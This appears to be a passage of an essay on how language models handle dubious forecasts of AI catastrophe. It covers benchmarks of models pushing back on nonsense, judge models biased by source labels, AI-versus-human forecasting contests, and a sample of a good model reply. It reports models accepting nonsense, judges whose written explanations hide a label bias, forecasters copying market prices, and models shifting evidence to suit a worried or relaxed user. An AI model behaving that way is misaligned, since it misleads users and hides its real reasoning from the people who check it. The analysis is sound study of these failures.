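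Three models grade each reply as clear pushback, partial challenge or accepted nonsense. According to Arena, the share of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 combinations of model and settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first, while the best models from OpenAI and Google reached 48%. More reasoning time often lowered a model's score. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra time to work on an answer rather than check whether the question makes sense. In May 2026, petergpt's project page *BullshitBench v2* added GPT-5.5 chat, which clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27.

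One weakness of the ranking is that its top model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is also one of the three judges. Another is that the judges agree on only about 80% of replies. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* objects that a model gets no credit if it recognises the nonsense, treats it as a metaphor and gives a useful answer. That objection is weaker for catastrophe forecasts, because a useful-sounding answer could leave the user believing the number.

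A more basic problem is that all 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. A model's rejection is informative only if the model also accepts sound claims. If it rejects 91% of nonsense and 20% of unusual but sound claims, a rejection multiplies the odds that a claim is nonsense by about 4.6. If it also rejects 80% of the sound claims, the factor is only 1.1. A reader can check whether the model accepts sound claims by giving it a careful forecast, like the librarian's, along with the doubtful one.

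Labels can also sway language models that judge answers. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested this by attaching different labels to answers and asking models to choose between them. The models favoured answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled as an ordinary person's, and both over answers labelled as a language model's or of unknown origin. They also favoured answers with a recent date. Their written explanations typically never mentioned the source label, and rarely did so in more than 2% of cases, so reading the explanations would not reveal the bias.

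Before asking a language model for a verdict, a user can delete the forecaster's name, job title and date, open a new chat with no memory of earlier ones, and avoid saying whether she wrote the text or agrees with it. Only the seventh check requires the name, so she can restore it then.

### How well do models forecast?

Models can also give their own probabilities, and on ordinary questions the best systems now do this about as well as the best people. The table compares the near tie that Wilson reported for summer 2026 with the five earlier Metaculus contests between professional forecasters and the best AI programs. Zero means the two teams did equally well.

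| Season | AI team's score against the professionals | Statistically clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The near tie applies only to the best programs. A team of all 274 programs scored −12.1 in the summer of 2026, and four of the ten professionals each outranked every program. Alexander writes in his November 2026 essay that general chatbots are about six months behind systems built for forecasting.

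ForecastBench provides a second comparison. By October 2025, the median member of the public had fallen to 22nd place on it. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On questions taken from prediction markets, a system from Cassi AI ranked above superforecasters for the first time. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that a few months earlier, the median superforecaster had expected AI to beat this benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

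Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when the forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Teams that discuss and update their forecasts usually do better. The institute had listed the age of the human scores as a caveat and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

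Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices ForecastBench shows them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined this using 423,396 resolved forecasts. On the benchmark's scale, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says "50%" scores 50. The institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, but would have scored about 70.9 by copying it. Of 527 entries, 442 did clearly worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, so comparing them with the AI systems is still fair in that respect.

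No market can pay out on human extinction, so a language model forecasting AI catastrophe has no informative price to start from. It will probably search the web instead and find Hubinger's post, the surveys of AI researchers and the expert panel. Its answer of 5% may then be a blend of published estimates, and a reader who has already counted those would be counting them twice.

Agreement between AI forecasters is weak evidence for the same reason. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked a FutureSearch system for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States will halve by 2040. Its estimate, based on 212 sources, was 7%. A system from a competitor, Preseen, estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%. These estimates are close, but nobody will know until 2040 whether they are good, and the two systems may have relied on many of the same web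 pages.

Forecasts about AI risk are also difficult because they often depend on a condition, such as rapid progress or a pause in development. Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. A year later, its experts told Alexander that the systems had probably still not caught up with top superforecasters on the conditional ones.

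de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, changed his mind about AI forecasters within a year, after five of them reached the top ten of a Metaculus contest. He works with Preseen, so he has an interest in their success, but he also says that they sometimes misapply probability or show too much confidence. He argues that a single probability is of limited use to people who make decisions, because they also need to know why something is likely and what would change it. A model's best contribution to the debate about catastrophe is therefore probably its explanation of other people's numbers.

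### What a good reply contains

Suppose a user shows a model the invented post and asks whether the chance of collapse is really 73.4%. A good reply might read as follows.

The 73.4% comes from multiplying an index reading by the share of earlier high readings that came before a "crisis". An index reading is not a probability, and the post doesn't define collapse, so the result doesn't measure how likely one is. The correlation of 0.97 shows that two things rose over the same 20 years, but not that one caused the other. Better-grounded estimates exist, though none is reliable. In 2026, an expert panel's median estimate for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among people with excellent forecasting records and 3%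 among AI experts. Individual answers varied far more, and some researchers at AI companies give higher numbers for much earlier dates. Neither the post nor its mistakes are a reason to change your own estimate in either direction. If you are using an estimate to make a decision, it helps to ask whether you would act differently at 1% and at 10%.

The reply begins with the basis for the number the user asked about. It gives each of the other estimates with its event and date, so the user can see that they are not interchangeable. It does not average them into a new figure, which somebody could quote as the model's own P(doom).

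A model can accept or dismiss a forecast too readily. It might praise the index as an original framework and offer to extend it to 2040, or it might call the post baseless and add that AI is only software. The second reply implies a risk near zero, which is also unsupported, even though it sounds more sceptical than accepting the post's 73.4%.

A user can test for this by asking about the investor's 0.01% in a new chat. The model should criticize that figure differently, since the investor made different mistakes, but it should offer the same better-grounded estimates. If it gives mostly high estimates to the worried user and mostly low ones to the relaxed user, it is adjusting the evidence to suit the user.
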